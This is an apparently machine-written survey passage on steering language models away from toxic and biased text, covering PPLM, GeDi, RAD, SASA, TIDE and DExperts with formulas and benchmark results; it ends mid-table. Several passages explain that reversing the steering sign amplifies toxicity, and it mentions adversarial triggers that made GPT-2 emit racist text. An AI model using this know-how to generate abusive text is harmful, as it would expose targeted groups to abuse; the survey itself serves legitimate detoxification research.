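# Steering language models toward or away from toxic and biased text

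## How generated text is steered, and what counts as toxic or biased

A large language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Attribute steering changes these probabilities, or the internal values the model computes them from, during generation to make a chosen property of the output more or less likely. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Researchers have steered models toward topics, moods and levels of formality, but much of the work concerns toxic language and biased portrayals of social groups, which developers usually want to eliminate.

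The field took shape around 2019 and 2020. Language models of the time were trained on huge collections of web pages and had learned insults from them. Most research groups couldn't afford to retrain a large model, and steering seemed to offer a cheaper fix. However, a method that makes toxic text less likely (suppression) can often make it more likely (amplification) after a change of sign, so the same tool may also help people who want abusive text. Many of the founding experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and their results are now mainly of historical interest.

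### From context to the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, set out the generation cycle compactly. The text so far goes in: the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already produced. Out comes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

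P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the middle logit changes the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token can still be chosen, but it is less likely than before. Changes of this size add up over a sentence because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next.

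Ordinary generation settings also reshape the probabilities. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review the common ones in *Beyond Tokens*: temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings control how varied the text is, while steering targets particular qualities of the text, such as toxicity.

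### The control formula

Write x for a text and a for an attribute, such as "not toxic". An ordinary language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text. The goal is p(x | a), the probability of the text given that it has the attribute. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built their method on Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the product must be rescaled to make the probabilities sum to one. The factor p(a | x) is the probability that text x has attribute a. Estimating it is a classification problem, which is much easier than writing text. Dathathri and colleagues' smallest trained classifiers had about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million for the GPT-2 model they steered.

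Language models generate text one token at a time, so the formula has to work on unfinished text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies it at each step, multiplying the base model's probability for a candidate token by the estimated chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. In an invented example, the base model offers three continuations of a heated sentence, and a classifier estimates how likely each is to end civilly.

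| Candidate | Base probability | Chance of a civil ending | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) raises the classifier's estimate to the power ω, called the control strength. A larger ω gives the classifier more influence, and ω = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. Only ω = 1 follows from Bayes' rule, but Krause and colleagues used higher values to steer the text more strongly toward the wanted class. Yang and Klein noted that they could easily make a similar adjustment in their own method, but chose not to because it departs from the probability they set out to model.

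The other setting is the direction of steering. If the same formula uses the chance of an *uncivil* ending instead, candidate A rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Reversing direction can be simpler in methods that add a term to the logits. Liu and colleagues steered toward positive or negative sentiment by changing the sign of α and keeping its size the same.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that an unchecked push toward the attribute soon produces sequences that are very improbable under the base model and no longer resemble normal writing. The formula also guarantees nothing in practice, since p(a | x) is itself an estimate.

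### Where the push comes from, and what steering is not

GeDi and FUDGE use a classifier to score each candidate continuation. DExperts instead uses two additional language models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. It raises the base model's logit for a token when the expert gives that token a higher logit than the anti-expert does, and lowers it when the expert gives a lower one.

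Text can also be steered from inside the model. Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and many recognisable properties of text correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. A steering vector is such a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure as adding the vector to the activations during generation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds α times the vector at every token position, where α sets the strength and sign of the push, and uses a run at α = 0 as the control. Dathathri and colleagues use a classifier's judgement to work out how to shift activations, so their method belongs to both families.

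Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and changes its parameters for every later user, whereas steering can be strengthened, weakened or turned off from one sentence to the next. Prompting changes only the input, for instance by asking for a polite answer. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, group prompting with the other methods that act after training. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that some authors also call prompting "steering", but reserves the word for changes to activations. The narrower sense is more useful for judging the methods because it separates them from prompting, their obvious competitor. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that activation steering often performs worse than prompting.

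Filtering is applied after the text has been generated. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. Yang and Klein point out that discarding every sample without the desired attribute would, in principle, yield exactly p(x | a), the distribution of text given that attribute. But if only one sample in a thousand has the attribute, the system has to generate about a thousand texts for each one it returns.

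### Toxicity, bias and regard

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API defines a comment as toxic if it is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Welbl and colleagues use this definition but caution that judgements of toxicity are subjective and vary with the reader's cultural background and the context. Typical disputes are over whether sarcasm or political anger is toxic.

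A toxicity scorer is a classifier that gives a text a number between 0 and 1. For Perspective API, that number is a probability. Welbl and colleagues stress that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic, not that the text is more severely toxic.

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as biased when it systematically produces text that inclines readers more favourably toward some groups than others. To measure this, the paper introduces *regard*, a label (negative, neutral or positive) for how a text makes a group appear. Its annotation guide labels "XYZ was a doctor at the hospital nearby" as positive and a sentence about XYZ working as a hotel waitress as having no clear impact. Suppose that, across hundreds of samples, a model completes "The man worked as" mostly with doctors and "The woman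 worked as" mostly with waitresses. That pattern is biased, but a toxicity scorer would have no reason to flag any of the sentences, since none is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

A sentiment analyser is not enough to measure regard, because it rates a whole sentence as positive or negative, while regard concerns the person in it. For example, a sentence saying that someone known for kindness died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. When Sheng and colleagues had people label texts for both, the labels had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how much respect someone enjoyed but only 0.70 for sentences about occupations, where the wording is neutral and the social judgement comes from the job itself.

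*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "bias" more broadly, defining social bias as any unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from long-standing imbalances of power. This includes discrimination in how resources are distributed, stereotyping, and derogatory language. Derogatory language about a group can therefore be both toxic and biased. A model that generated equally insulting text about everyone would be toxic but not biased in Sheng and colleagues' sense.

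### The RealToxicityPrompts test

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard test of toxic output. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a corpus of English web pages linked from Reddit and scored them with Perspective API. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This produced about 100,000 prompts averaging a dozen tokens, of which 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Gehman and colleagues had autocomplete systems in mind, where a user types something innocent and the software suggests the rest.

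Two metrics summarise the outcome, and the unsteered models of 2020 did badly on both. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
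|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Size made almost no difference. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the GPT-2 version in this test was more than a thousand times smaller.

Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts, so a model can have a toxicity probability of 0.50 when much less than half of its output is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk and the samples were independent, a model with about 2.7% toxic continuations would get that score, and the same model would score 0.24 if tested with 10 samples per prompt. Real prompts differ a lot in risk, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 samples per prompt for Dathathri and colleagues' method, because it took 14 seconds per continuation against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so its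 scores may look better than they should compared with those of the other methods.

Welbl and colleagues found that 20-token continuations can give too little context for a judgement, and that cutting the text off at that length sometimes leaves part of a harmless word that looks like a rude one.

A steered model could score zero for toxicity by producing gibberish, so researchers also measure fluency, usually through perplexity. A second language model reads the text, and perplexity expresses how surprising it finds the tokens on average:

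perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 25 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues measured about that for unsteered GPT-2. Lower perplexity usually means smoother text, but there are exceptions. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and scored the results with an older GPT model. The generated lines averaged 44.3, while Shakespeare's own averaged 333.8 because the scoring model was trained on more modern English. Dull, repetitive text scores low because it is easy to predict.

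### Completion models and instruction-trained models

All of this early work used raw text-completion models, which continue whatever text they are given. Given the first half of an angry forum post, such a model generates a plausible second half. Researchers used these models because they were available, matched the autocomplete setting, and produced enough toxic text for a reduction to be detectable. The last reason still holds. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) chose pretrained models because these have had no safety training and are more likely to produce toxic text when given provocative prompts. They also kept the 20-token continuations.

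The assistants most people use today have been further trained on instructions and human preferences. They answer requests and can decline them, whereas a completion model would extend the text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared the raw and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The toxicity figure was 20.33% for the raw version and 2.58% for the instruction-trained version on non-toxic prompts, and 98.75% and 62.79% on toxic prompts. The paper defines this figure loosely, so the gaps between versions are more informative than the levels. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also reports low toxicity scores for most of the models it covers, with high scores in some extreme cases.

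So a method that halves GPT-2's toxicity has much less toxicity to remove from a modern assistant, at least on ordinary prompts. But later training can undo part of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection to compare instruction-trained models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. Under a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 17.72% for the instruction-trained models and 41.93% for those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Explicitly banning toxic content lowered the second figure only to 40.89%. Kini and colleagues also found no toxicity evaluations in the developers' technical reports they checked, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the toxicity of some widely used systems is less well documented than that of GPT-2.

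## Steering with a classifier that judges the text as it is written

The hard part of using the control formula is estimating p(a | x), the chance that a text has the wanted attribute, at every token and quickly enough to be useful. Five methods published between 2019 and 2026 estimate it in quite different ways, which largely explains how slow each method is, how well it works and who can run it.

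### PPLM: editing the stored context

Dathathri and colleagues' Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM, 2019) edits the record that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps of the text so far. The visible text stays unchanged. This record, called H, holds two vectors for every token at each layer, a key and a value. When the model computes the next token, the keys determine how much each earlier token counts and the values determine what information it contributes.

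For each new token, the model first does a forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output, and a small classifier on top of it estimates p(a | x). The next token doesn't exist yet, so the classifier receives a blend of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. A backward pass then computes a gradient, which gives, for every number in H, how much log p(a | x) would change if that number rose slightly. PPLM moves H a short way in the direction that makes the attribute more likely:

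ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

ΔH is the accumulated change, which starts at zero, and α is the step size, which sets the control strength. The denominator normalizes the gradient by its length, and γ sets how strongly. Dathathri and colleagues repeat the update three to ten times, run the model again with H + ΔH in place of H, and sample a token from the new probabilities.

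Two brakes keep the text readable. The update includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered distribution p̃ has moved from the original distribution p:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σᵢ p̃ᵢ · log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

It grows quickly when steering favours tokens that were very unlikely before. PPLM then samples from a weighted geometric mean of the steered distribution p̃ and the original distribution p, proportional to p̃^g · p^(1−g), with g usually between 0.8 and 0.95. With g = 0.9, a token that steering had raised from 0.0001 to 0.4 falls back to about 0.17 before rescaling.

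As an optional last step, PPLM can generate several passages, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one the classifier scores highest. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative sentiment, human annotators found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered passages, 41.5% with this ranking alone, 39.6% with the gradient alone and 73.7% with both. Ranking helped much less with topics such as religion or space, raising the share of on-topic passages from 11.1% to 15.8%, while the gradient alone raised it to 46.9%. Ranking works only when the base model already produces the desired kind of text fairly often. GPT-2 does produce non-toxic text that often, so ranking should contribute substantially to detoxification with PPLM.

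Dathathri and colleagues suppressed toxicity by using a toxicity classifier and following the gradient that lowers the classifier's estimate of toxicity. They acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could raise it. They used prompts naming three ethnic or religious groups, as well as adversarial triggers, which are strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text.

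| Prompt | Toxic output, unsteered | Toxic output, PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Names Asian people | 10% | 6% |
| Names Jewish people | 12% | 4% |
| Names Black people | 8% | 10% |
| Adversarial triggers | 63.6% | 4.6% |

The fall after adversarial triggers is very large and statistically significant. The result for ordinary prompts is much weaker. Two rates fell and one rose, and all three started so low that a few passages could account for the changes. One possible reason for the contrast is that an optimiser tunes triggers to the exact state of one model, so almost any shift in H might break them. If so, the 4.6% is weaker evidence than it seems that PPLM can control toxicity in general.

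### Why another team measured almost no effect

Liu and colleagues ran PPLM as a baseline for DExperts and found that it had almost no effect on toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 0.520 for plain GPT-2 and 0.518 with PPLM.

The metric can't explain this, because it would have shown a large effect even though it records only the worst of 25 continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, halving the share of toxic continuations would have lowered the figure from 0.520 to about 0.31.

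A weak push alone doesn't explain PPLM's poor result, because perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.58, which shows that PPLM was changing the text. The mismatch was more extreme in Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiments, where steering toward positive text raised the share of positive continuations on neutral prompts only from 50.0% to 52.7%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 142. This suggests that PPLM pushed the text in a poor direction, so the most likely cause is the classifier or its fit with the model. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has more than twice as many parameters as the version PPLM was developed on, and had to retrain the classifier for it. Their test also scores all 25 continuations of a prompt, so if these were produced without ranking, PPLM lost the step that had nearly doubled its success with sentiment. No published test changes these factors one at a time,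 so the cause remains a guess.

Other measurements fall in between. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) reports that PPLM lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.70 to 0.66 on 2,000 toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues reported a larger drop on non-toxic prompts, from 0.48 to 0.17, but they used 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for plain GPT-2. With 10, plain GPT-2 might have scored as low as 0.23. Welbl and colleagues applied PPLM to their own model, trained on a cleaned web corpus, and it still scored 0.25 on non-toxic prompts and 0.76 on toxic ones.

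PPLM probably reduces toxicity somewhat in most set-ups, but the size of the reduction is hard to predict. It is also very slow. Liu and colleagues needed about 25 seconds to generate a single continuation of up to 20 tokens.

### GeDi: the same text under two labels

A classifier can also steer generation without gradients by scoring each candidate token, as FUDGE does for the most likely ones. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes tens of thousands of classifier runs per generated token. Krause and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", which uses a language model as the classifier.

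They trained a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on online comments, each with a label in front marking it as toxic or non-toxic. During generation, this small model processes the text so far twice, once under each label. Each pass yields a probability for every possible next token, so two passes cover the whole vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns the pair of predictions into a classification. With c for "non-toxic" and c̄ for "toxic":

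P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) / [P(c) · P(x | c) + P(c̄) · P(x | c̄)]

Here x is the text including the candidate token, and P(c) and P(c̄) are the prior probabilities of the two labels. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by P(c | x)^ω and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the base model gives two tokens, A and B, equal probability at the start of a text, and the two labels have equal priors. The small model gives A a probability of 0.01 under the non-toxic label and 0.04 under the toxic one, so A's chance of being non-toxic is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. The figures for B are 0.03 and 0.02, which gives 0.6. With ω = 2, the weights are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.6² = 0.36. After rescaling, A has 10% of the probability and B has 90%. With ω = 1, the split would be 25% to 75%.

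GeDi has two refinements that the example leaves out. It divides the log probabilities by the length of the text, which Krause and colleagues found made generation more robust when lengths vary. It also removes the candidates with the lowest P(c | x), as long as the remaining ones hold a set minimum share of the total probability.

Comparing a model's predictions under two labels cancels out whatever the predictions have in common. Krause and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on film reviews. When that model continued the openings of book chapters in a positive tone by itself, annotators said that 55% to 61% of its passages resembled film reviews. When it only guided GPT-2 XL, 2% did. A guide trained on angry comment threads should likewise affect how toxic the text is without making the base model write like a comment thread.

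GeDi is much faster than PPLM. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model at 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.060 seconds to generate each token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

To test detoxification, Krause and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to provoke aggression but not openly toxic, and had people rate 100 samples per model. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, while two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. GeDi therefore reduced the average's distance from the minimum score of 1 by roughly 60% to 70%. Linguistic quality, rated from 1 to 4, did not fall. It averaged 3.23 for GPT-2 XL alone, and 3.44 and 3.25 with GeDi.

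Liu and colleagues retested GeDi and confirmed that it reduces toxicity, but not that it preserves text quality. Toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.217, while perplexity rose from 25 to 60. Much of the disagreement about quality may come from how the two teams generated text. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, which favours fluent text, while Liu and colleagues sampled at random from the likelier tokens. GeDi's reduction in toxicity held up in both settings, unlike PPLM's.

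### Reward-augmented decoding: a cheap judge for large models

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, went back to scoring candidates one by one and made it affordable. Their method, RAD, takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each to the text in turn, and has a reward model give each result a score ρ between 0 and 1. It then samples from

softmax(z + β · ρ)

where z holds the k logits and β is the control strength. Adding βρ to a logit multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by e^(βρ), so only differences in reward matter. At β = 50, a token whose reward is 0.02 higher than its rival's gains a factor of about 2.7, and one with an advantage of 0.1 gains a factor of almost 150.

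The reward model is GPT-2 Small, which Deng and Raffel fine-tuned on two million comments with human toxicity labels. Because the model scores unfinished text during generation, they trained it to predict a comment's final label from every unfinished version of the comment, with more weight on the longer versions. The model processes text from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change what it has already computed for earlier tokens, and RAD can save those results. This reduces the number of tokens processed when scoring k candidates at each of m steps from the order of k·m² to the order of k·m.

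The saving matters most when the classifier is small and the language model is large. Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but only by 1.03 for LLaMA 65B, a model Meta released in 2023 with 65 billion parameters. GeDi's multipliers, recalculated with GPT-2 Small as the guide, are 1.9 and 1.01. PPLM's is 4 for both, because it computes gradients through the base model itself. These estimates of computation can differ a lot from measured running times. In Krause and colleagues' timings, PPLM was about 50 times slower than plain generation.

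In Deng and Raffel's tests on GPT-2 Large, RAD reached a lower average maximum toxicity than any other method they compared, including several that retrain the model. The same reward model also lowered the toxicity of the LLaMA models.

### SASA: using the base model as its own judge

A separate reward model may be unnecessary if the base model's own activations already distinguish toxic text from harmless text. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* with a method called "self-disciplined autoregressive sampling" (SASA).

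They ran about two million labelled comments through the base model and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each. The vectors form two overlapping clouds, one for comments with no toxicity and one for the rest. Ko and colleagues model the clouds as Gaussian (bell-shaped) with means μ₁ (non-toxic) and μ₂ (toxic) and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes their common spread. The best dividing surface between two such clouds is flat, and a formula gives it directly, with no gradual training:

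w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

The vector w points from the toxic side to the non-toxic side, and b is the midpoint between the means. For each candidate token, SASA computes the margin, the signed distance of the resulting text from the boundary:

m = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖

where g is the model's activation vector for the text with that token added. A softmax over the margins gives each candidate a share π, and SASA samples from softmax(z + β · π).

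The formula has the same form as RAD's but uses a different classifier. Ko and colleagues prove that it gives the best possible trade-off between a high expected share π and a small KL divergence from the original distribution, with β setting the relative weight of the two. The proof covers one token at a time and assumes the margin is accurate, so it can't guarantee clean text if the boundary is in the wrong place or if a harmless token leads into a toxic sentence.

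Their results are strong on GPT-2 Large and on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with no instruction training. The table gives toxicity probabilities at the highest control strength they tested. The "challenging" prompts are a subset of Gehman and colleagues' collection that reliably drew toxic text from earlier models, and AttaQ is a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | RAD | SASA |
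|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2 7B, non-toxic | 0.190 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2 7B, challenging | 0.974 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Llama-2 7B, AttaQ | 0.379 | 0.085 | 0.018 |

Nearly half of the challenging prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Ko and colleagues then added a ban on 403 offensive words. This cut the average maximum toxicity left by the derived boundary by more than half, from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Either much of the toxicity left before the ban was swearing, or the toxicity scorer is most sensitive to swearing.

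SASA did better on an instruction-tuned model. It lowered the toxicity probability of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on the challenging prompts from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes toxicity easier to detect from the activations. A fifth of the maximum control strength was enough for most of the reduction. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, reports a toxicity probability of 0.208 at that setting.

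They also ran one small test of bias. Without steering, 6.6% of prompts about American actresses led to toxic text, compared with 3.1% of prompts about actors. Both RAD and SASA evened out the rates. This is a narrow kind of fairness, because removing nearly all toxic text evens out toxicity between any two groups without changing how the remaining text portrays them.

Ko and colleagues warn that the scores they copied from older papers may come from different versions of Perspective API. The papers seem to differ in other ways too, since Ko and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.6 for plain GPT-2 Large, while Liu and colleagues measured 25.5 with the same scoring model and sampling rule. Only the results for RAD and SASA, which Ko and colleagues ran themselves, can safely be compared with each other. SASA was also faster than RAD. A Llama-2 test took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 hours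 with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD, though neither method reused saved computations.

### TIDE: a gradient from toxicity scores alone

PPLM needs a classifier that it can differentiate, and services such as Perspective API return only a number. Saglam and Kalogerias showed in 2026 that the number is enough. Their method, TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the model. Call the embeddings X and the toxicity score of the resulting continuation Φ(X). TIDE adds small random disturbances U₁ … U_N to X, generates and scores a continuation for each, and averages:

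g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

where μ is the size of the disturbances. If a disturbance raised the toxicity score, its direction enters the average with a positive sign, and if it lowered the score, with a negative sign. The sum points roughly toward higher toxicity, so TIDE takes a step the other way (stepping forward instead would raise toxicity, as Saglam and Kalogerias note). It repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, and it keeps the embeddings within a set angle of the originals. Eight or sixteen disturbances per step were enough, even for vectors with thousands of entries. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into tokens, they got the original prompt every time. The shifts are too small to turn one word into another, yet they change the continuation.

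They compared TIDE with earlier methods on 1,199 challenging prompts. The main test used three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable token nearly every time. A second test used 25 continuations at temperature 1.0, the usual setting in this field. The table shows the share of prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation.

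| Method | Toxic share, temp. 0.1 | Perplexity, temp. 0.1 | Toxic share, temp. 1.0 | Perplexity, temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.639 | 4.13 | 0.991 | 7.66 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.46 | not tested | not tested |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.120 | 5.50 | 0.485 | 10.79 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.046 | 7.21 | 0.226 | 12.22 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.621 | 4.20 | 0.443 | 13.57 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.53 | 0.000 | 13.98 |

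SASA barely works at temperature 0.1. A model at temperature T divides its logits by T before the softmax. Two tokens whose logits differ by 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1.0, but at 0.1 the difference becomes 10 and the less likely token's probability drops below 0.01%. SASA's adjustment is then too small to matter. RAD works better, presumably because its rewards can differ by more than SASA's shares, which have to add up to one across all the candidates. For Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, SASA only lowered the toxic share from 0.637 to 0.595 even at temperature 1.0. Its success in the original paper evidently depends on the sampling settings and the model.

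TIDE's near-zero figures overstate how well it works, because it optimises against the same scorer used to test it. It stops when Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the test counts continuations that Perspective API scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias checked this by rescoring the same texts with Detoxify, an independent open-source scorer, and comparing TIDE with RAD at similar perplexity. Average maximum toxicity was nearly tied on GPT-2 Large (0.114 for TIDE, 0.121 for RAD) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 against 0.127). TIDE kept a clear lead on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model (0.112 against 0.145), and on Qwen3-4B (0.091 against 0.237).

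The comparison also omits an obvious competitor, a plain filter that generates many continuations and returns the one with the lowest score. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIDE scored 17 continuations per step and took about three steps per prompt, so an equivalent filter would choose from roughly 50. At temperature 0.1 the filter might not help much, because the continuations would be nearly identical, but at 1.0 it could be hard to beat. TIDE averaged 9 seconds per prompt on this model, compared with 1 second for RAD, although it took 3.3 seconds or less on half of them.

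### What access each method needs

The choice of method depends on access to the model as well as on toxicity scores. A developer with the model's files can run any of the five methods, while a customer of an online service sees only what the service returns.

| Method | Needs from the base model | Needs besides | Work for a new base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Stored keys and values, gradients | Tiny classifier built on the model's activations | Retrain the classifier |
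| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | Labelled language model with the same vocabulary | None if the vocabulary matches |
| RAD | Logits of the top k tokens | Reward model | None |
| SASA | Logits and activations | Labelled comments | Recompute the boundary |
| TIDE | Control over input embeddings | Toxicity scorer | Retune the step sizes |

GeDi and RAD need the least access to the model. They can be used with a service that reveals the probabilities of its most likely next tokens, and their judges can be reused across models. Saglam and Kalogerias describe TIDE as suitable for black-box models because it doesn't use logits, activations or gradients. But users can't submit altered embeddings to a service that accepts only text, so in practice TIDE needs an open-weight model or the provider's cooperation. It also has to query its scorer dozens of times per prompt. Perspective API closes at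 the end of 2026, so anyone who adopts TIDE will need a different scorer, and the steering will inherit any blind spots that scorer has.

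## Steering by adding and subtracting the predictions of other models

DExperts (Liu et al.) steers a language model using the difference between the predictions of an expert model and an anti-expert model, so it needs no classifier. Later methods get a similar contrast from a single model.

### The DExperts formula

At each step, all three models read the same text and give every token a logit. Write z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. DExperts samples the next token from

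softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax cancels such constants. Adding logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, which gives an equivalent form:

P̃(token) ∝ P(token) · [P⁺(token) / P⁻(token)]^α

This is a product of experts, a way of combining models by multiplying their probabilities. If the expert gives a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, α = 2 multiplies the token's base probability by four before rescaling. The expert and anti-expert were trained on the same kind of online comments, so any boost they both give to comment-like text cancels out in the ratio, leaving mostly the difference in toxicity. GeDi also compares two predictions, but it turns them into a class probability, which can't exceed 1, while the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit.

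In an invented example, three tokens could come next in a reply.

| Token | Base logit | Expert minus anti-expert | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 2.0 | +0.5 | 50.6% | 80.6% | 10.0% |
| fine | 1.5 | 0 | 30.7% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| idiot | 1.0 | −1.0 | 18.6% | 1.5% | 73.6% |

With α = 2, the logits become 3.0, 1.5 and −1.0. With α = −2, they become 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, and the insult goes from the least likely token to the most likely. The logit of "fine" stays at 1.5, but its probability falls in both cases because another token's logit rises.

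The ratio between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities is unreliable for rare tokens, because probabilities this small are mostly noise. Suppose the base model and the expert both give a nonsense token a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the anti-expert gives it 1 in 100 million. The ratio is 1,000, which α = 2 turns into a factor of a million, making the nonsense token more likely than every sensible one. DExperts therefore keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability, and sets all other logits to minus infinity before adding the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits. As a result, steering in either direction can only re-rank tokens that are already plausible under the base model.

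### How much toxicity DExperts removes

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They steered GPT-2 Large with α = 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. "Large" and "small" in the table refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert.

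| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on non-toxic web pages | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
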